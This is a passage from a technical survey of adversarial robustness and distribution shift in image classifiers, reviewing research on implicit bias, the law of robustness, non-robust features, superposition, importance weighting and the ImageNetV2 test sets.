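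The proof requires fewer examples than input dimensions, so it does not cover datasets such as CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 3,072 dimensions. Vardi and colleagues therefore ran experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ randomly labelled random points, where $d$ is the input dimension. At least 92 per cent of the points ended up at or near the minimum margin, and one small change flipped the network's classification of all of those. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

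In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed the restriction to training examples. Their data form $k$ clusters with centres nearly at right angles, and all points in a cluster share a label. The training set must include every cluster but can be very large. The trained network classifies almost all new points correctly, but a change of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ flips its classification of almost all of them. Another network of the same type classifies new points just as well and withstands changes of length $\sqrt{d}/8$, so when there are many clusters, the trained network is far more fragile than it needs to be.

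Near a given point, the robust network responds only to movement along the direction of that point's own cluster, while the trained network responds to all $k$ directions, much as a linear classifier would, so an attacker can use them together. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example would be accurate and robust.

In this setting, training produces a fragile network even though a robust one is available, so neither the data nor the number of dimensions forces the classifier to be fragile. This is strong theoretical support for objective mismatch. It is less clear how far the result applies to photographs, because the networks have one hidden layer and photographs from different classes share far more structure than clusters at right angles do.

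### When training finds robust solutions

Min and Vidal traced the problem to the activation function. They argue that on clustered data, the units of a ReLU network learn only the average direction of each class. With $K$ clusters whose centres have length 1, a change of length about $1/\sqrt{K}$ is then enough to fool the network, or about 0.1 for 100 clusters. A network whose units point at individual clusters could withstand changes of up to about 0.71. No classifier could do much better, because that is half the distance between two centres.

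To favour individual clusters, they multiplied each ReLU's output by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's weights. A unit that points at the average of 50 clusters has a cosine of about 0.14 with any one of their centres. If the multiplier is the squared cosine, the unit's response to that cluster falls to 2 per cent of its former value. A unit that points directly at the cluster keeps its full response, so the multiplier encourages training to separate the clusters.

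Min and Vidal proved the robustness figures for two classifiers that they wrote down explicitly. It is partly a conjecture that training arrives at those classifiers, which they support with a preliminary analysis and experiments. They report that the new activation made shallow networks much more robust on real data sets. If the conjecture holds, changing the design can reverse the bias towards fragile solutions without adversarial training.

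Even when training converges to the most robust solution, it may take too long. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) analyses a network with two ReLUs and two training examples, the numbers −1 and +1. The best threshold between them is 0, at a distance of 1 from each. The paper proves that gradient descent approaches this threshold, but for almost all starting weights the error after $t$ steps is proportional to $1/\ln t$. This is because the threshold equals a ratio whose numerator converges to a constant set by the starting weights, while the denominator grows only as fast as $\ln t$. Halving the error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, say from a thousand to a million, and halving it again requires a trillion.

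Smorodinsky and colleagues think it highly unlikely that larger networks converge faster, but they have not proved it. The result concerns the last stretch of training, and a network that starts with nearly balanced weights may be close to the best threshold throughout. Slow convergence also limits how well the theorems about fragile solutions apply in practice, since they too describe the limit of infinite training. In their experiments, Vardi and colleagues raised the learning rate by 10% every 100 iterations and trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, far lower than the loss at which developers normally stop.

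### The law of robustness

In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a law of robustness that relates a network's size to its Lipschitz constant, which is its steepest slope anywhere. A network can fit $n$ noisy $d$-dimensional examples with about $n$ parameters, but it needs at least about $nd$ to keep that slope moderate as the problem grows. For CIFAR-10, that is about 154 million parameters instead of 50,000.

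The reasoning uses concentration of measure again. Suppose the inputs lie evenly on a sphere of radius 1 and the labels contain random noise. Any fixed function with Lipschitz constant $L$ takes nearly the same value almost everywhere on the sphere, with typical deviations of at most about $L/\sqrt{d}$. The chance that it happens to follow the noise at all $n$ examples is then roughly $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network design with $p$ parameters can produce only about $e^{p}$ noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. One of them can be expected to fit the noise only if

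$$p \gtrsim \frac{nd}{L^2}.$$

With fewer parameters, a network can still fit the examples, but only by being steep somewhere.

The 154 million figure depends on the same assumption as the sphere argument, that the data spread out in all $d$ dimensions. If the effective dimension is closer to 20, the requirement drops to about a million parameters, and every CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained was larger than that. Size is also necessary but not sufficient. Frei and colleagues point out that their fragile solutions occur at any width, so training can miss a robust solution even when the network has more than enough parameters for one.

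Other researchers have extended the law to data of any distribution within a bounded region, where the slope must grow at least as fast as $n^{1/d}$. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) builds on this version, which assumes much less than the original but also guarantees much less. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004, and even in 20 dimensions it is only 1.7.

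More and colleagues connect the law to a different problem, that robustness on the training set often fails to carry over to new data. Suppose that noise alone gives even the best possible predictor an average squared error of $\sigma^2$. A network that fits the noise has a lower error, $R$, on its training examples. If an attacker can move each input by $\rho$, the network's outputs change by at most $L\rho$, so its attacked training error is at most $(\sqrt{R} + L\rho)^2$. On new data, no predictor can do better than $\sigma^2$. The gap between the two is therefore at least

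$$\sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\big)^2 .$$

With $\sigma^2 = 0.25$, $R = 0.04$, $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the attacked error is at most 0.09 on the training set and at least 0.25 on new data. So a smooth network that has memorised noise looks robust on its training examples but is not robust on new data. This may partly explain why Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network resisted attack so much better on training images than on test images, though a shortage of examples can produce such a gap without any noisy labels.

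### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore and colleagues blame adversarial examples on the high dimension of a network's "perceptual manifolds". A class's perceptual manifold is the set of all images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90 per cent. They hypothesize that a manifold with very many dimensions passes close to every possible image, so any photograph of a dog would have an image nearby that the network confidently labels "cat". Training can change the dimension of these manifolds, but it cannot change the number of pixels and can do little about the dimension of the data.

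They sampled the region by starting from an image of random noise, following the gradient that raises the class's probability, and stopping once it passed 90 per cent. They then measured the samples' participation ratio. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of their main directions, this is

$$\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Four equal variances give 4, while variances of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 1.6, because most of the variation lies along one direction.

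For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 per cent clean accuracy and no robust accuracy, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural photographs of a class, it was about 10. Across 18 networks, mostly from the RobustBench ranking, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust. In one network with 71 per cent robust accuracy, the ratios for deer, dogs and horses were 80, 133 and 140, and samples from those classes looked like the animals, while samples from ordinary networks looked like noise.

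They found the same in CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. They searched for images that CLIP gave a similarity score of at least 0.6 with a caption. Real photographs usually score about 0.3 with a simple caption. The images they found for captions such as "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. A caption of random letters gave the same result.

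In a simplified model, the region is an ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional space. Its average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to the maximum. This supports the link between dimension and distance, but it doesn't explain changes as small as real adversarial ones. A squared distance of 50 is a Euclidean distance of about 7, four times as far as the usual CIFAR-10 budget allows an attacker to move.

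The choice of starting point matters more. Random noise varies equally in every direction, so a million noise images would have a participation ratio of about 3,063. The ordinary network's samples had almost exactly that ratio. The search stops as soon as the network is confident, and for networks with high-dimensional regions it had hardly moved by then. The samples were still nearly the noise images it had started from, so their dimension largely reflects the starting points. Had the search started from photographs, it would presumably have stayed close to them and given a far lower figure. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the search from photographs and found slightly shorter distances than from noise, but they didn't compare the dimensions.

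The samples are still valid, since the network confidently assigns each of them to the class, but the dimension and the distance are not independent pieces of evidence. A network with a steep response needs only a small step from any starting image, so its samples keep the full spread of the noise. A network with a gentle slope has to change each image much more, which gives the samples more in common and lowers the participation ratio. The 90 per cent threshold adds to the difference because it selects unusually strong examples only for the robust networks. Ordinary networks often give the right class a probability of at least 95 per cent on photographs they classify correctly, but robust networks give it only 60 to 70 per cent.

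Robust classifiers can also have high-dimensional regions. For example, a classifier that tells black images from white ones by average brightness can be fooled only by an obvious change, as in Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem. Yet it would confidently label almost any noise image "white" after slight brightening, so samples found by this method would span nearly every dimension. One of the 18 networks, trained with the one-step method of Wong and colleagues, had 43 per cent robust accuracy, but its region for frogs still had a participation ratio of 3,016. Salvatore and colleagues' claim that robustness requires low-dimensional regions is therefore too strong. The distances they measured are stronger evidence, but finding an image that the network confidently labels "cat" close to every image shows the network's vulnerability over a wider range of inputs without explaining its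 cause.

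## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

The explanations so far attribute brittleness to the shape of the network's function, its training or the geometry of its inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that it comes partly from the data. On their account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and ordinary training uses them because they lower the loss. An attacker can then cause an error by replacing such a pattern with one that predicts another class.

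In *Malevolent Machine Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Ilyas distinguished two kinds of evidence. A floppy ear still indicates a dog after someone slightly changes its pixels. A very faint pattern may indicate the class just as well, but a small change can hide it.

### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They rescale each feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

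$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0 .$$

It is robust if it still agrees when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

The artificial classification problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, contains both kinds of feature. The strong feature matches the label 95 per cent of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attack of 0.08 lowers this only to 0.82. The average of the weak features, once rescaled, has a usefulness of 0.97, but the same attack lowers it to −0.97. Ilyas and colleagues then looked for such features in real photographs.

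### Removing the non-robust features

If non-robust features cause the trouble, ordinary training on images without them should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues built such images from CIFAR-10 in four steps:

1. Train a network adversarially, with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image, record the activity of the network's last layer before the class scores.
3. Take another training image at random and alter it by gradient descent until it produces nearly the same activity.
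4. Give the altered image the label of the image from step 2.

Any pattern that the robust network ignores should stay as it was in the randomly chosen image, whose class is unrelated to the new label. Only the features that the robust network uses should therefore predict the label. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in step 1.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
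|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, images built with the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.5 to 48.2 per cent, so the fragility of ordinarily trained networks depends partly on the data. Adversarial training still achieves much higher robust accuracy. Part of this gap arises because the constructed images differ from real photographs. The network reached 62.5 per cent on new images constructed in the same way.

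### Learning from images with the wrong labels

In the other experiment, a new network could learn only from non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong class for each training image and used PGD to alter the image, by at most 0.5 in the Euclidean norm, until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the wrong class, so the whole training set looks mislabelled to a person. They trained the new network on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

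When they chose the wrong classes at random, the new network classified 63.3 per cent of the test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. In a stricter version, they always chose the next class in the list, so deer were labelled "dogs" and dogs were labelled "frogs". Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, accuracy was 87.9 per cent with random classes and 64.4 per cent with the next class in the list, compared with 96.6 per cent for training on the original images.

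The result is hard to explain if the faint changes are meaningless, because the labels were shifted. In this training set, an image labelled "dog" shows a deer with a faint change towards "dog", and the images that show dogs are labelled "frog". A network that learned from what people can see would therefore label a normal photograph of a dog "frog". If the faint changes had merely exploited a quirk of the first network, the new network might have learned to detect that quirk, but this would not have helped it on normal photographs, as Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) point out in *Discussion and Author Responses*. The new network classified 43.7 per cent of normal photographs correctly and gave the shifted answer for only 16.2 per cent, so it must have learned faint patterns that also occur in normal photographs of the class.

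A control experiment supports this reading. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the changes, the new network got 5.8 per cent of the test photographs right and gave the shifted answer for 65.5 per cent. Those changes apparently contained too little evidence of the target class to outweigh the visible object.

Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed to similar linear functions. Networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data are likely to learn many of the same faint patterns, and an attack that reverses those patterns will fool all of them. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled normally trained versions of the designs that had learned most from these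 images.

### The replies of 2019

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the relabelling result with their own code.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the faint changes might contain weak traces of robust features. With random labels, the visible object carries no information about the label, so a network could learn from even a slight trace of the target class. Goh trained a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features. It reached 23.5 per cent accuracy when trained on the random-label images, so robust features do explain part of that result. Training on the shifted-label images gave 6.8 per cent, which is below the rate for guessing,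 so the result from that stricter test still holds.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) also identifies a flaw in the definition. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a sensitive but useless one gives a feature that formally counts as useful and non-robust. Ilyas and colleagues agreed, but replied that such mixtures cannot explain their experiment, because an attack would reverse only the useless part and the new network would learn to connect the useful part with the wrong label.

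Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify images correctly from unaltered images with wrong labels. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1 per cent test accuracy, and collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images, with the first network's wrong answers as labels, classified 49.7 per cent of the test images correctly. In another test, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those labelled pictures recognised 91 per cent of handwritten digits. Wallace concluded that the labels pass on information about the first network, a process called distillation.

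The original team accepted this description but denied that it was a rival explanation, because distillation explains how information passes from one network to another and the dispute is over what that information is. If a network classifies a horse on grass as a frog because the picture is green, a new network trained on that mistake can learn that green suggests "frog", which helps it recognize real frogs. The new network can do well on real photographs only if the features it learned are useful there.

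### Adversarial examples that are not features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that contain no useful features of the target class. The attack moves an image $x$ of class $y$ towards a wrong class $t$ for one network $f$, while keeping the right answer for ten other networks $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$. It does so by lowering

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

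If all the networks use some faint pattern of class $t$, adding it would raise the second term, so the attack has to find a weakness peculiar to $f$. When each pixel value could change by at most 8/255, the attack fooled $f$ on 98.6 per cent of images, almost as often as PGD. Nakkiran tried the altered images on a newly trained network, which assigned them to the target class only 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for PGD.

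Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with both attacks. In the table, "correct" means the true class of an unaltered test photograph, and "shifted" means the next class in the list.

| Source of the altered training images | Budget | Correct | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, PGD on an ordinary network | 0.5, Euclidean | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Nakkiran, PGD | 2.5, Euclidean | 33.2% | 27.3% |
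| Nakkiran, new attack | 2.5, Euclidean | 2.8% | 70.8% |
| Nakkiran, PGD | 8/255, maximum | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, new attack | 8/255, maximum | 2.5% | 75.9% |

With the new attack, the networks learned almost nothing except the visible objects and their shifted labels. So adversarial examples without useful features do exist for real photographs, though the usual attack mostly finds examples that have them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls the examples without useful features "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights.

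Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no fragile patterns. The images were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and one label in ten was wrong. Pixel values ranged from −1 to 1, and a linear classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. A network trained until it fitted 99.9 per cent of its 10,000 examples, including those with wrong labels, changed its answer on nearly every test image after a change of 0.01 per pixel. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data. This agrees with the law of robustness, since fitting noisy labels forces a network's output to change sharply somewhere in response to small changes in the input.

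Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They had claimed that removing the bugs from a network will not make it robust as long as it also relies on fragile features, and Nakkiran's examples do not contradict that. They added that examples which neither transfer nor teach a new network anything are further evidence of a link between transfer and shared features.

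The reply is convincing on both points, but it also says that networks trained on the shifted-label images learn the faint patterns better than the visible objects. That held in the reply's own experiment and, narrowly, in Nakkiran's Euclidean one. With the maximum-norm budget, the network followed the visible objects 40.4 per cent of the time and the faint patterns 23.7 per cent. The faint patterns clearly predict the label, but how strongly a network prefers them depends on the attack and the set-up.

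### Are they useful for anything else?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a truly useful feature should help with more than one kind of learning. They built robust and non-robust versions of two data sets and trained networks on them, both with labels and with three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They fitted a linear classifier to the features each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached on the original images.

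On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust images scored 0.645 with labels but only 0.074 with contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains a network to match two altered versions of the same picture. The robust images scored 0.880 with labels and 0.775 with contrastive learning. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that networks trained on the robust images had little robustness under AutoAttack with a maximum-norm budget, a harder test than the Euclidean attacks of 2019.

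These results limit the sense in which these patterns are "useful", but they do not contradict the relabelling experiment, which tested only whether the patterns predict the label. The comparison may also be harsher than it looks, because training without labels does little to favour a faint pattern over the stronger ones in an image, even if the faint pattern would predict the class.

### Superposition

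The 2019 experiments examined patterns in the data but did not establish how a network stores them. Researchers who study the inner workings of networks often assume that a layer represents each feature (any property the network represents, such as fur or a wheel) as a direction. A layer with $d$ units has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, however, the layer can store many more features by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet network, computes scores for 1,000 classes from a layer of 512 units.

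Overlapping features interfere. Let feature $i$ have strength $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, of length 1, so that the layer's activity is $h = \sum_i a_i v_i$. Reading off feature $j$ gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum is the interference, and it is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other. For example, a network might represent three features in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8), and answer with whichever feature has the highest reading.

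| | Strengths of features 1, 2, 3 | Layer activity | Readings of features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.5, 0.4, 0 | (0.5, 0.4) | 0.50, 0.40, 0.02 |
| After a push on feature 3 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | (0.44, 0.48) | 0.44, 0.48, 0.12 |

The answer changes from feature 1 to feature 2, although the attacker changed neither feature and feature 1 is still the strongest. In three dimensions, the directions could be at right angles, and the same push would then change only the reading of feature 3. A real layer may hold thousands of features, and many tiny pushes can add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues described for pixels.

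### Experiments on superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They trained toy networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them. Across 30 networks, vulnerability to attacks with a Euclidean size one-tenth that of the average input rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition and roughly halved the average interference between features.

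Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a full-sized network, so in ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to reconstruct a layer's activity from a few active features out of a large set. Reconstruction was better for networks that had undergone stronger adversarial training, as expected if those networks represented fewer features. This evidence is indirect, since a layer whose activity varies less might also be easier to reconstruct. The ResNet-18 results also do not test Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples.

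In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used a task in which the right answer is always known. Each input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the right class is the one with the largest total. A linear network had to pass this information through a narrow layer. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any attack budget. When the number of dimensions was fixed, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes grew.

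PGD also changed the inputs almost exactly as the interference formula predicts, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. This agreement is partly expected, because the predicted direction is the gradient of a linear network and PGD follows the gradient. The transfer results are more informative. When the pieces of evidence occurred independently, networks trained from different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When classes occurred together in a strong pattern, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98 per cent transferred. Transfer can therefore come from a shared arrangement of features as well as from the features themselves.

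Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on photographs, with a narrow layer before the class scores. An attack that makes the network label a truck as a car also changes the scores for horses and ships, and they predicted these side effects from the angles between the class directions. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between prediction and result was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. So interference between classes in the last layer explains little about attacks on a network with enough dimensions there, and ordinary networks with enough dimensions are still easy to fool. Interference in earlier layers might matter more, but the main experiments did not measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability and that it complements other explanations.

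### Do the two accounts compete?

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected them by proposing that adversarial training makes a network abandon its non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store and so less superposition. Elimadi used the same kind of toy network as Gorton and Lewis, but made 30 of the 100 features strong and 70 faint. At all four levels of sparsity tested, the adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 faint features, while the ordinary network dropped none at two of those levels.

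The match is exact partly because of how Elimadi set up the test. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input size, about 1 or more with these settings, while a faint feature never exceeded 0.2. The attack could overwhelm any faint feature, so keeping one was of little use. The network also reconstructed its inputs rather than predicting labels, so "non-robust" here means only "faint". Elimadi acknowledges that this is an approximation and that the idea needs testing in real networks.

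Fragile predictive patterns and crowded feature storage are compatible explanations, and either can produce adversarial examples alone. Tsipras and colleagues proved that making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy. Their proof covers every classifier, however it stores its features, so fragile patterns are enough. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, the attacks left the true class unchanged, and adversarial examples appeared only when the layer was too narrow to store each feature separately. A network trained on photographs could easily have both problems, since using many faint patterns also means storing many features.

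Researchers disagree about what makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature's robustness by how it behaves on the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which other features overlap with it. Nakkiran had already objected that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data, so the data alone does not determine which of the two a network will learn.

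### Feature compression

Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, argue that networks are brittle because they use too little of the available evidence. In their simplest case, there are $d$ random examples in $d$ dimensions, each in its own class. The network gives each example a score of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others. If the network is linear, the score for a class can depend only on the part of its example that is at right angles to all the other examples, and not on anything it has in common with them. That part is about 1 unit long, while the whole example is about $\sqrt{d}$ units long.

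An attacker needs to change only this small remainder. With 10,000 dimensions, a change of a few units is enough, whereas a classifier that picks the nearest example can withstand changes of about 70 units. Gao and colleagues prove similar gaps for some deeper and nonlinear networks and report that trained networks, including some trained on ImageNet, match their predictions.

On this account, the gradient's direction matters more than its size, and that direction captures only part of what separates the classes. Gao and colleagues also suggest that supposedly non-robust features may be fragments of robust ones, in which case removing them from the data would be a mistake. But their simplest case has one random example per class, so there is no pattern for new examples to share, and it does not explain why a network trained on mislabelled, slightly altered images can recognise normal photographs.

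## Accuracy when the data change

An attacker can mislead a network by reversing the faint patterns in photographs, but a network can also lose accuracy on ordinary data from a new source, as the pneumonia network did at a third hospital. The distribution shift may cause such a failure, or it may only expose a weakness the network already had, such as reliance on hospital-specific cues.

### Types of shift

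Let $p(x,y)$ be the probability of meeting input $x$ with label $y$. It is a product of two factors,

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

where $p(x)$ describes which inputs occur and $p(y\mid x)$ how likely each label is for a given input. Researchers classify shifts by what changes:

- *Covariate shift* changes $p(x)$ but not $p(y\mid x)$. A hospital starts to treat older patients, but a given X-ray indicates pneumonia as often as before.
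- *Label shift* changes how common each label is, $p(y)$, but not what the inputs for each label look like, $p(x\mid y)$. During a flu epidemic more patients have pneumonia, but it looks the same on an X-ray.
- *Concept shift* changes $p(y\mid x)$. In 2017, American guidelines lowered the systolic threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130, so a reading of 135 now meant a diagnosis.

Label shift also changes the probability of a label given the input. Suppose a certain shadow appears on the X-rays of 80 per cent of patients with pneumonia and 10 per cent of patients without it. At one of Zech and colleagues' training hospitals, 1.2 per cent of patients had pneumonia, so a patient with the shadow would have about a 9 per cent chance of having the disease. At the other, where the rate was 34.2 per cent, the chance would be about 81 per cent.

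Concept shift causes errors even in a model that was perfect before the shift, because the correct answers change. This loss of accuracy is therefore not brittleness. Under covariate shift, the rule relating inputs to correct answers stays the same. A model that had learned this rule for every input would lose accuracy only if the new inputs were more ambiguous. Any further loss depends on what the model learned.

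A shift in the data does not always reduce accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) analyses networks that predict from tables of data and give the same answer for every input far enough from the training data. For forest plots at new elevations, that answer was a poor match for the trees that grew there. For women in a census data set, always answering "low income" was more accurate than the model's usual predictions, because fewer of the women had high incomes.

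### Importance weighting

Under covariate shift, developers can train for the new data without new labels. Let $q(x)$ describe the inputs met in use. The average loss in use is

$$\sum_{x,y} q(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,L(x,y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,L(x,y).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the training source, with each example weighted by $w(x) = q(x)/p(x)$. This method is called importance weighting, and Shimodaira analysed it in 2000.

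Suppose 90 per cent of the training patients are under 65, but only half of the patients in use are. The weights are then 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for younger patients and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for older ones. Training has to choose between two models:

| | Error, under 65 | Error, 65 and over | Average on training data | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 30% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Model B | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

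Ordinary training selects A. Weighting raises A's average training error to 17.5 per cent and leaves B's at 10, so weighted training selects B. But weighting also adds noise. A weighted average over 1,000 patients is only about as reliable as an unweighted one over 360, because the 100 older patients carry half the weight.

Weighting helps here because neither model is best for both groups. Shimodaira showed that unweighted training is better in large samples if the chosen type of model can match the true relationship exactly.

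A network that fits every training example does not have to choose between the groups either. Its loss is close to zero on both, and weighting does not change that. If the network classifies an example correctly by a large margin $m$, the logistic loss is about $e^{-m}$, and the weighted loss is

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of 5 therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$. This matters if margins are around 2 but hardly at all once training has pushed them to 50. The margin problem that Vardi and colleagues' networks approach in the limit does not include these weights. Weighting can still help if developers stop training early or penalise large parameters, since both keep the margins small.

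### A bound on the new error

In 2010, Ben-David and colleagues published a bound on how much a shift can hurt a classifier with two classes. Let $e_S(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$ on the old source and $e_T(h)$ its error rate on the new one. Then

$$e_T(h) \le e_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda .$$

The new error is at most the old error plus two terms. The first, $\tfrac12 d(S,T)$, measures how much the sources differ in ways that this type of model can detect. Two models of this type may disagree more often on one source than on the other, and the term is the largest such gap that any pair can produce. The second, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error that a single model of this type can achieve on both sources. It is large if the correct rule has changed.

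The proof compares $h$ with the model $h^*$ that achieves this lowest combined error. On the new source, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement there is at most $\tfrac12 d$ higher than on the old source. On the old source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding the error rates and $\tfrac12 d$ gives the bound.

For flexible networks, the bound is usually too loose to be useful. Suppose a network can distinguish X-rays from the new hospital from the old data without error. Then one possible model never reports pneumonia, and another reports it for every X-ray from the new hospital and for none in the old data. These two models always agree on the old data and always disagree on the new, so $\tfrac12 d = 1$ and the bound allows any error rate. The bound is loose because it includes every difference that some network could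 respond to, whereas the actual loss depends on the differences that the trained network does respond to.

### Rebuilding the test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could to avoid any distribution shift. For ImageNet, they collected photographs uploaded to the same website in about the same years, and paid workers to select those that showed each class. The resulting test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images.

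Every model's accuracy fell. The best ImageNet model dropped from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent, and AlexNet dropped from 56.5 to 44.0 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the best model dropped from 98.4 to 95.5 per cent. Chance could account for only about one point in either direction.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old ImageNet test set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. If years of tuning models on the same test images had inflated the old scores, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones.

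Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images probably differed from the old ones. They had recorded what share of workers selected each image. On a version of the test set with an average share of 93 per cent, models scored 2.1 points higher than on the original images. On the main version, with an average of 73 per cent, they scored 11.8 points lower. The original images had an average of 71 per cent, so by this measure the main version should have been no harder. Part of the discrepancy is statistical, because with only about ten workers per image, some images got a high share by luck. In a 2020 reanalysis, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that correcting for this leaves only 3.6 points of the drop unexplained.

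On the CIFAR-10 images that were hardest for the models, average human accuracy was about the same in the old and new test sets, so the new images were harder only for the models. A CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues lost about as much accuracy as other models with the same original score.

### Corrupted images

Other test sets change the images on purpose. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 corruptions, such as noise, blur and snow, to ImageNet test images at five strengths each. It became the standard test of how well networks trained on clean photographs perform in unfamiliar conditions.

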